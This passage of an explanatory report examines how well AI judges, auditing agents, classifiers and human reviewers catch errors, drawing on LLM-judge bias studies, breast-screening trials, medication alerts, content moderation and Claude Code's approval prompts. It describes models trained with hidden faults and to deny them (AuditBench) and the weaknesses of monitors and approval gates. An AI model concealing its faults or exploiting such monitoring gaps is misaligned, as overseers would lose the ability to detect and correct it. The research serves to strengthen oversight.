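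Judges also respond strongly to superficial features. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between the length of an answer and its rating for wordiness was 0.87 for language-model judges and 0.44 for people. Length is a reasonable clue to wordiness, but a long answer on a complicated subject can still be concise. The judges' ratings of a model's behaviour also tended to match the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same answers did not. At the benefits agency, a judge might therefore rate the system as cautious, as the system describes itself, when caseworkers would see no sign of caution. Using several judges or reversing the order of the answers can reduce random variation, but does not remove a bias that all the judges share.

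It is harder to measure whether judges favour their own outputs. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may prefer its own text because the text is better. Researchers have tried to separate bias from quality by using tasks with verifiable answers or adjusting for quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites one study that adjusted for quality and still found that judges favoured models from their own family, and another that found the same preference when judges worked from written criteria. An agency that buys its AI system and its judge from the same supplier will therefore probably get somewhat lenient verdicts.

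### Whether models make the same mistakes

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favour any model that resembles them, even one from another company. The test needed a measure of similarity that did not simply reflect accuracy, because two very accurate models agree on most questions even if their errors have nothing in common.

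They started from an existing measure called error consistency. It counts how often two models are both right or both wrong (c_obs) and compares this with the agreement expected by chance (c_exp):

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies. If both models are right 90% of the time, they would agree in 82% of cases by chance. If they agree in 91% instead, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5, and both are wrong in 5.5% of cases, compared with the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The second model, though 90% accurate overall, is then also wrong in 55% of the cases the first gets wrong. When the two accuracies are equal, k equals the correlation r in the earlier formula for correlated misses.

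Error consistency treats two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ. It also ignores how probable each model considered the possible answers. Goel and colleagues corrected both problems in a measure they call CAPA, for multiple-choice questions. It keeps the formula for k but changes its two ingredients:

c_obs = average over all questions of Σ p₁(o)p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

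In these formulas, p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. CAPA is 0 if the models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and positive if they agree more often. Counting different wrong answers as disagreement makes sense for auditing because an agency can send any disagreement to a person, who may find that both models are wrong.

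The researchers had nine AI models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation was legitimate, because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained significant for every judge. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%.

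Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Harder questions did not seem to explain the trend. If it continues, a more capable auditor could make fewer errors than the one it replaces, but its remaining errors could be more like those of the system it checks. The results are correlations from multiple-choice tests of older, less capable models, so they do not show how often a current judge would miss a faulty refusal letter.

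### People, auditors and both together

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's tests of CriticGPT, a language model trained to find mistakes in code written by ChatGPT. It reports that such critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors working with a critic reported fewer of these imaginary bugs than the critic alone, but missed about as many real ones. The contractors therefore improved precision, as the reviewer does in the flag-and-review design.

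Later experiments compare people, AI and the two together more directly. The table includes both studies from *Confirmation bias*, in which people saw a model's answer or talked to the model and then decided for themselves. In the other experiments, people and AI answered separately, and software chose between the AI's answer and the majority view of several people.

| Experiment | People alone | AI alone | Together |
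|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: checking facts | 80.6% | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Xu and colleagues: knowledge, reasoning and deception | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Shi and colleagues: safety-related judgements | 62.5% | 65.3% | On average 0.3 points below the better of the two |
| *Confirmation bias*: talking to the model | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| *Confirmation bias*: researching its answer online | 73% | 75% | 74% |

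Only the fact-checking experiment shows a clear gain over the better of the AI judge and people working alone. The combination succeeded because people did better than the judge on sentences where the judge's confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the judge was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Handing those sentences to people produced a net gain of about 31 correct verdicts. At the reported speed and number of ratings per sentence, this took roughly 60 hours of human work, or about two hours for each additional correct verdict. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences, which probably overstates the gain a little, but the combination also beat the judge when they later collected new human ratings.

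Xu and colleagues' gain of 0.4 points is about four of 952 cases, which is too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the AI wrong in only 8.9% of cases, and these were hard to identify from the AI's confidence. Shi and colleagues found more room for improvement, as people corrected Sonnet in 12.7% of cases. Software that always chose the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0%. But the researchers tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human help, and even the best selection rule for each produced no gain on average. Shi and colleagues had deliberately chosen tasks that were difficult for models. The people in all three experiments were online workers, not specialists.

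Confidence may be the wrong basis for dividing the work between people and AI. In the records of possible sabotage, Xu and colleagues found that people noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the model was better at finding sabotage hidden in routine operations. Learning to defer could use this pattern. Shi and colleagues tried a method that divided the work by content. It captured more human corrections than one of their confidence-based methods did, but also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones.

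### What to show the reviewer

DeepMind's experiments suggest that reviewers should see the judge's evidence but not its verdict. Jain and colleagues divided people into ten groups and gave nine of them different parts of the judge's output on the low-confidence sentences. People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict were right more often than unaided people when the judge was right but less often when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

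People who saw only the search results and selected quotations were more accurate than those without help when the judge was right (79.3% compared with 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). When the researchers combined the judge's verdicts with the majority view of people who saw this evidence, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of that increase may have come from practice, because the assisted ratings came from a later round that earlier participants could join.

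The help became less useful as people gained practice. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% at the start. Showing people evidence no longer improved their accuracy significantly, and showing them the judge's full output and confidence made them less accurate. A benefits agency that tested its screens on new caseworkers would therefore need to test the screens again once the staff had gained experience.

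Shi and colleagues also found that people who had help from the model corrected far fewer of its errors. When Sonnet was wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for people who saw three possible answers from the model. When Sonnet was right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the same help, so overall accuracy hardly changed. For detailed plans that an AI agent could not safely carry out, the miss rate rose from 10.3% to 18.8%. The researchers caution that their comparison does not establish that the help caused these differences.

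Dividing a case into smaller questions helped with questions about long documents, but not with deception. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break each task into parts, answer the easy ones and leave the rest to people. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI system might be deceiving the user, the model produced questions about the gardening advice and none about whether the system was acting suspiciously. If an automated auditor decides what reviewers look at, the reviewers may never reach the question the agency wanted them to answer.

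### When a model helps people check its own claims

The two studies in *Confirmation bias* tested how people check a model that they know is usually right. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave an initial answer, talked to an OpenAI model and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on three of the four. The paper gives the model as GPT-4 in one passage and GPT-3.5 in another, and both are now old.

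Talking to the model raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's own 75%, so people would have done better by accepting every answer the model gave. Before the conversation, half the participants had also seen the model's best argument for each of the two answers. This group scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not significant. The arguments did help when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Telling participants about a possible bonus had no significant effect.

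In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer although the model had first given the wrong one. In 20 of these, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in the model's answers, combined information from different questions, or did both. This kind of cross-examination takes skill, but it would be less useful against a model that is consistently wrong.

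In the second study, people had more time and access to outside evidence. The researchers hired 106 freelancers through Upwork, a website for contract work, and gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks. They showed participants a detailed answer from GPT-4 to each question and told them that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Participants then researched each question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI.

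Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its own answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. GPT-4 had chosen one translation because its verb meant "weep" and the other's meant "scream". It suggested looking up both verbs first, then checking whether the phrase for "at the funeral" was correct. This is sensible advice, and a benefits system could similarly show the caseworker which payslip to check against the tax record.

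The suggestions did not improve accuracy. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first wave of the study, the suggestions made people significantly less accurate (72% compared with 74%). The disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions. But that wave was smaller, and because both changes were made at once, their effects can't be separated.

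The quality of the suggestions may be part of the explanation, since specialists thought that only about 40% of them would lead a non-specialist's research in a useful direction. But whenever GPT-4 was wrong, the specialists considered at least one suggestion useful, so people usually had a lead that they failed to follow or use. After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that people gained confidence in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. In the Lojban example, confirming the funeral phrase would not show whether the verb was correct.

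Ten other people answered the questions using online research but without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. The group is too small to show that working without AI is better. But the people in the main study spent roughly 1,700 hours on research and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave.

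The studies also cast doubt on the more encouraging results of a 2022 experiment, in which people talking to a language model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. The researchers re-examined its data and found that, on factual questions, longer conversations were associated with less accurate answers. They suggest that people may have answered the questions they already knew and trusted the model on the others. This strategy works when people know things the model does not, but that advantage shrinks as models improve.

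### Agents that audit other models

An auditing agent can also investigate a model before release. The agent is a language model that writes test messages, reads the target model's replies and chooses what to try next. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 underwent this kind of audit before release. It also describes Petri, in which an auditing model invents a situation, simulates the software the target would use and holds a long conversation with the target to look for specific bad behaviour.

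To measure how well such agents work, researchers need models whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of an existing model, each with one of 14 hidden faults, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit the fault when asked. The auditing agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its fault. An audit counted as successful if another language model judged that any guess matched the planted fault.

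With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The most effective extra tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many fragments of text for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Some tools that look inside the target model helped with the easier targets, but none matched this result overall. Sheshadri and colleagues found that an agent might use a tool too little, fail to separate useful evidence from noise, or draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence.

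The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned the fault from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned it from example conversations. Real faults may differ from both kinds, because they can arise unintentionally in training.

Allowing the agent ten guesses per audit leaves people with many guesses to check. If each successful audit contains one correct guess, 100 audits with the best tool would produce 1,000 guesses, of which 58 would be correct. At 20 minutes per guess, a reviewer would need 333 hours to check them all, and the agent would still have missed the fault in 42 audits. Every model in the benchmark had a planted fault, so the success rate does not measure how often the agent would report a fault in a model that has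 none.

The choice of test situations also affects which faults an auditor finds. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent results from Petri's standard situations, its overall success rate was slightly lower, at 30.9%. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17, but found a fault concerning animal welfare in 37 instead of 60. An organisation that used only one method would get a misleading picture of which faults were absent. *ANCHOR* adds that some auditing models refuse to play a malicious user or do it badly, which makes the target look safer than it is. *ANCHOR* proposes its own auditor as a remedy, so its criticism of the others needs independent confirmation.

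### Whether AI has to oversee AI

In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim argues that organisations have no choice but to rely on automated auditors. Kazim is co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells software for governing AI. He points out that a fraud system may assess millions of payments an hour and that the record of an AI agent's work can be too long for anyone to follow. When such a system fails, the damage spreads before a person notices. Kazim wants separate AI systems to monitor these systems, stop them if necessary and report serious risks. As in Shark's proposal, people would set the standards.

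The point about volume is hard to dispute. Even at five seconds per payment, checking a million payments an hour would take almost 1,400 people working without a break. This supports automating the checks, but not specifically with a second language model. A fixed rule can also check every payment, and it does not share a language model's mistakes in reading text. The argument is weaker for decisions that can wait. The agency's AI system may draft a refusal in a second, but the agency can hold the letter until a caseworker has read the file.

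Kazim accepts that a system should not monitor itself, and relies on a second system being separate from the first to make it trustworthy. Yet models from separate companies can make the same mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini, compared with 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. Suppose each check is wrong in 10% of cases. If errors were independent, a second model would be right in 90% of the cases the first got wrong. With a correlation of 0.60, it would be right in only 36% of those cases. A person whose errors had a correlation of 0.41 with the first model's would be right in 53% of them.

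These percentages are only a rough guide, because the correlations come from difficult questions on which both models were wrong about a third of the time. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. A judge that would have misread a payslip may still detect that the refusal letter gives a different income from the tax record, if somebody supplies the record. Before paying for a second model, the agency could collect a few hundred errors that its AI system has made and count how many the proposed auditor catches, since the auditor's accuracy on ordinary cases would not show this.

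## Results from medicine and online platforms

Breast screening provides some of the largest field tests of people and software checking the same cases. Screening programmes follow women for years, so researchers can count many of the cancers that every check missed. Screening software examines X-ray images, hospital prescribing software examines doctors' orders, and platform software mostly examines users' posts. Hardly any of this software checks another AI system, so the results show how well people and software can check cases together, but not how well software can audit AI.

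### One reader or two in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could pick out the scans that need only one. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that a computer randomly assigned women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a program called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

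Radiologists saw the score from the start. On scans scoring 8 or more, the program could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read the scan before turning the marks on. The riskiest 1% or so of scans carried a special flag, and radiologists were told to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so the same 16 people read scans from both groups.

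*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last round. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the published rates.

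| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

The AI-supported group had a 29% higher detection rate with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The researchers set out to show that interval cancers would be at most 20% more common with AI. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result met that target. ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but the trial did not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval also allows for an increase of up to 18%.

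If every interval cancer counts as a miss, the miss rate was 19.5% with AI and 26.2% without it. Most of this improvement comes from the extra cancers found at screening. The AI-supported group had 76 more of those but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in that group overall. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and others might never have caused illness.

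Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating harmless cancers. It is somewhat reassuring that AI-supported reading did not detect more low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are often harmless.

Radiologists did not simply follow the software, recalling only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scans it gave the special flag. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that radiologists must make the final decision to keep false positives low. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial does not support letting software clear scans by itself. The trial also cannot show whether the scores or the marks helped more, because the AI-supported group received both.

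### A second look in Germany

The German study PRAIM, reported in Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, tested software with two functions. It tagged the scans it rated least suspicious as normal. It also had a "safety net" that was triggered when a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious. The software then marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. The radiologist could accept or reject the suggestion.

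Among 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 scans met the threshold for the safety net. The software showed a prompt for 2,233 of them, and radiologists accepted 1,077 prompts, or 48%. The accepted prompts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about one diagnosis for every 11 prompts shown. Every scan had two readers, so the other radiologist might have caught some of these cancers without the prompt, although Eisemann and colleagues say that the programme would otherwise have missed them.

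Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 prompts. Some rejections may have spared women unnecessary tests, and others may have led to missed cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up.

The radiologists also caught cancers that the software had missed. In the AI group, they recalled 1,905 women whose scans had been tagged as normal and found 20 cancers. That is 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about seven in the AI group as a whole. The researchers calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, the estimated gain in cancer detection would have fallen only slightly, from 17.6% to 16.7%, and recalls would have been 15% lower than with standard reading.

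This is useful evidence for a flag-and-review design. It also shows the trade-off, since 20 women would have been diagnosed later so that almost 1,900 others could avoid a recall. The calculation leaves out any cancers in normal-tagged scans that the radiologists also missed.

### Why the German evidence is weaker

PRAIM is an observational study. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI software or their usual viewer, so women were not randomly assigned to the AI group. Some radiologists used the AI software to read scans tagged as normal, then switched to the other viewer for the rest. They switched because the AI software at first lacked a useful zoom function and its annotations were awkward to share with colleagues who used another viewer. This moved many of the suspicious scans into the comparison group.

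Before any correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the comparison group had 6.0. Eisemann and colleagues then gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the set of radiologists reading them and whether the scan was tagged normal. This changed the rates to 6.7 and 5.7, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the correction.

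The correction is reasonable, and the result held up under several other methods. However, the correction could still miss differences between scans that lacked the normal tag. For example, if radiologists moved the hardest of these scans to their usual viewer, the two groups would remain unequal. Randomisation protects MASAI against this problem because a radiologist's preference could not affect which group a woman joined. PRAIM has the advantage of variety, with 119 radiologists at 12 sites using machines from five manufacturers, while MASAI used one type of machine and one reading centre.

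Other studies of AI in breast screening tested different arrangements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, combined MASAI with two of them: a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of two radiologists, and a Korean study in which a single radiologist had AI support. It found a detection ratio of 1.13 (interval 0.83 to 1.55) but advised against using the figure. An organisation planning a hybrid scheme should look for evidence on the specific arrangement it intends to use.

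The person who makes the final decision can also overrule the software when it is right. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past scans from 50,000 women at two British centres. AI replaced the second reader, and 22 human readers settled the 8,732 cases that needed arbitration. This arrangement performed about as well as two human readers. The arbitrators removed many of the software's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some women it had flagged who later developed cancer. A programme that counted only the false alarms its arbitrators removed would miss these cases.

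### Medication alerts

Hospital prescribing software also checks a decision a person has already made. When a doctor enters an order, the software compares it with the patient's record and shows an alert if, for example, the drug could harm someone with weak kidneys. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed the research on overrides because many studies had found they were common.

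*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78.2% of 4,120 kidney-related alerts over three years. Researchers examined the records behind 289 overrides and judged 85 of them (29.4%) appropriate. In most of the appropriate cases, the patient's kidney function had dropped temporarily or was fluctuating around the limit for the drug.

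The 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 kidney alerts overrode 90.5% of them. The others still overrode 70% on average, so repeated exposure to this alert cannot fully explain the overrides. Kidney alerts were only about 2% of all alerts in the system, and doctors may have learned to dismiss them by dismissing the rest.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* gives a different reason for overrides, which is that many alerts are not clinically relevant. The study covers 374,133 medication orders, which produced 39,286 alerts, about one for every ten orders. Researchers reviewed 382 alerts and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. The share for all alerts was probably higher, because the researchers had chosen 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode.

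A high override rate can mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings or that the software is producing poor ones. The first calls for changes in how doctors respond, and the second for better alerts. A hospital needs to check a sample of overrides against patients' records to find out which problem it has. The same applies to a benefits agency whose caseworkers dismiss most flags.

Low precision does not fully explain why doctors override alerts. Only about 9% of the prompts in PRAIM led to a cancer diagnosis, yet radiologists accepted almost half of them. The two percentages measure different things, so the comparison is rough. PRAIM's software prompted radiologists on fewer than one scan in 100, and each prompt showed exactly where to look. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds reading scans that met the threshold for the safety net, compared with 30 seconds for scans with no AI verdict.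 People seem more likely to take a prompt seriously when they rarely see one and have time to examine it, although neither study tested this directly.

Hospitals might try to reproduce these conditions by showing fewer alerts. The two medication studies cannot show whether that works, because they only examined existing alerts. Doctors might pay more attention to the remaining alerts, or they might keep dismissing them out of habit. Silencing all 382 alerts in the reviewed sample would also have removed 28 relevant ones.

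A hospital could test removing one type of alert by hiding it on randomly chosen wards while the software kept recording when it would have appeared. Pharmacists could check the orders before patients received the drugs. The hospital could then compare how many dangerous orders doctors placed on each set of wards, and see whether doctors heeded the remaining alerts more often where that one was hidden.

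### Moderation decisions and appeals

Online platforms use software and people to decide which posts to remove, restrict or leave up. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge these decisions, first through the platform and then through an independent dispute body. It also requires large platforms to undergo independent audits. Pingen reports in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* that users contested 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures over two years. Platforms reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million.

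The 30% covers only contested decisions, including ones made by people, so it is not the error rate of automated moderation. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses the 6,000 that were mistakes. Its error rate would be 0.6% if every uncontested removal was right and 98.6% if every one was wrong. Neither extreme is likely, but the true rate cannot be calculated from the appeals alone.

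Some users are also more likely to appeal than others. Someone who earns a living from videos has more reason to contest a removal than someone who loses a casual comment, and some users may not know that they can appeal. A fall in appeals could therefore mean that moderation has improved or that users have given up. Harmful posts that the software missed are even less likely to appear in appeal figures, because the people who posted them have no reason to complain.

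Other users can report such posts. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body, accepts cases about harmful content that a platform has left up as well as content it has removed (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to Davies (2026) in Euronews. These cases can reveal errors the software missed, but only if somebody notices the post and pursues a case.

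According to Pingen, independent bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, compared with 30% when the platforms reviewed their own decisions. This does not prove that platforms judge themselves too leniently, because users who go to an outside body may have unusually strong cases. The bodies also reviewed only about 1,800 disputes by Pingen's count.

The European Commission says platforms must separately report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. How useful these figures are depends on how the platform obtained them. Rechecking a random sample of automated removals would show roughly how many were wrong, but not what share of violating posts the system missed. The Commission says a common reporting format now makes it easy to compare how many decisions platforms take in areas such as scams and the protection of minors. Comparing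 their error rates fairly would also require common rules for drawing samples and judging posts.

What counts as an error is less settled in content moderation than in medicine. Creatives Unite's *DSA* reports that in the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions. A platform reviews such decisions against rules it wrote, so if those rules are vague, it could report few errors because almost any decision would be defensible.

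### Meta's product-risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has used people to review whether changes to its products could harm users. These reviews cover important algorithm updates, new safety features and sharing rules. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of them. Automating the review of algorithm updates is closer to AI auditing AI than anything in the medical studies.

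According to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, product teams would fill in a questionnaire and an automated system would assess the risks from their answers. Meta said products in the EU would continue to go through a separate process.

Meta told Fortune (2025) that technology makes low-risk decisions more consistent and that people still assess new or complex issues. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that NPR had mischaracterised the plans. According to Meta, they had nothing to do with replacing human reviews.

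Critics doubt that the automation would be limited to low-risk decisions. NPR reported that, according to the documents, Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. A former employee objected that engineers are not privacy experts. Engadget's *Meta will reportedly soon use AI for most product risk assessments* says current and former employees warned that AI could miss serious risks that people would have found.

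Both accounts could be partly right. Perhaps 90% of product changes are low-risk, and specialists could then spend more time on the others. Deciding which changes are low-risk is the difficult step. If the system relies on a questionnaire, a product team that does not recognise a danger will probably not mention it, and the people who might have noticed it will not see the proposal. If 900 of 1,000 changes skipped human review and the system had misjudged 1% of them, nine risky changes would go ahead without a specialist's opinion.

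Meta could test its claim by running the system on the original questionnaires for past changes in which reviewers had found serious problems, and counting how many the system would have approved. It could also have specialists assess a random sample of new automated approvals from scratch, without relying on the product team's answers.

### Conditions behind the screening results

Cancer screening programmes can check whether their results were right. Women with suspicious scans have further tests, including a biopsy if doctors still suspect cancer, and many of the cancers that screening missed later appear in a cancer registry. Platforms have no comparable test to confirm that a post is hate speech. For Meta's reviews, harm may take years to appear and may be hard to trace to one product change.

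The radiologists in the Swedish trial were also well prepared. Of the 16, 14 had more than five years' experience, and those with two years or less could not read scans alone. PRAIM's radiologists had training on what the software's tags and prompts meant before using them. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez says MASAI's results may not apply elsewhere, partly because its readers were experienced. He also notes that the trial tested one AI system in one country.

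Researchers measured errors while there was still time to act on them. Before the MASAI trial began, they set a minimum acceptable detection rate of 3 cancers per 1,000 women. After enrolling 80,000 women, they found a rate of 6.1 and continued the trial. Software still needs to be measured after a successful test, because it can behave differently in a new clinic. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a trial deployment of Google's software at 12 British sites, where its results did not affect patients' care. The data differed enough from the earlier test data that the software's threshold needed resetting.

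In breast screening, the radiologist has the narrow task of looking at a standard set of images and deciding whether to recall the woman. Sánchez also finds a benefit in colonoscopy, where software that pointed out possible growths during the examination raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. Evidence that AI helps with open-ended diagnosis is much weaker. Deciding a benefits claim from a few documents is closer to screening than to reviewing everything that could go wrong with a new product.

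None of these studies varied the conditions one at a time, so the relative importance of each is uncertain. The conditions may not last, either. Sánchez describes a study in which doctors' detection of precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, so something else may have caused the fall. Even so, an organisation that relies on people to catch the software's mistakes should regularly test how well those people work without it.

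A benefits agency could meet most of these conditions by training its caseworkers, setting an acceptable miss rate and keeping the task narrow. Learning the true outcomes would be harder, because the agency has no registry of wrongful refusals and, like a platform, hears mainly from people who appeal. When it samples its decisions, it could fill part of this gap by contacting the claimants as well as rereading their files.

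## Human review of AI agents in software work and AI laboratories

A reviewer of a refusal letter or a scan judges a single result, but an AI agent takes many steps to reach its result, and any of them can do harm. Suppose the benefits agency turns its system into an agent that looks up tax records, emails employers, updates the claimant's file and sends the decision letter. A caseworker could check the agent's plan, its tool calls (the instructions it sends to other software), the results that come back, or the finished claim. If each claim takes 20 steps, 100,000 claims involve two million steps. Checking each step for 30 seconds would take about 16,700 hours, twice as long as reading every file in the earlier example.

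Checking only the finished claims would be quicker, but by then the agent may have emailed a claimant's medical history to the wrong employer. Checking each step separately can also miss harm, because steps that look acceptable on their own can be harmful together. For example, opening a medical file and emailing an employer are both routine, but the combination can expose the claimant's medical history.

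Most of the evidence on reviewing agents comes from software development, where agents write code, run commands and change systems that other people use.

### Approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, still asked users by default to approve every file change and every command when the company launched an alternative in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By Anthropic's own count, users approve 97% of these prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The company takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

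The 97% approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are safe. If one command in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, more than users did. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, but they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another design.

To measure inattention, researchers need commands they know to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Auto mode, a classifier that approves or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

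People rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, although the people who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start.

According to the published counts, the testers would have added little to the classifier. They stopped only six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

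The testers had no code or data of their own at risk, and developers may read more carefully when their own work is at stake. Anthropic gave no false-flag rate for the trial, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run longer, so an independent replication would be valuable. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large, and an approval prompt seems a poor safeguard when the user sees dozens a day.

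### Classifiers that approve or block actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the classifier works. Fixed rules first let through actions with little potential for harm, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checks the rest before they run. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons for longer about anything it has flagged. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to allow something harmful.

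When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, a person takes over the approvals. A false flag therefore usually means the agent has to try again, but it takes none of the user's time. At the benefits agency, a caseworker has to review a false flag.

In Anthropic's tests, the second look sharply reduced false flags but let more harmful actions through.

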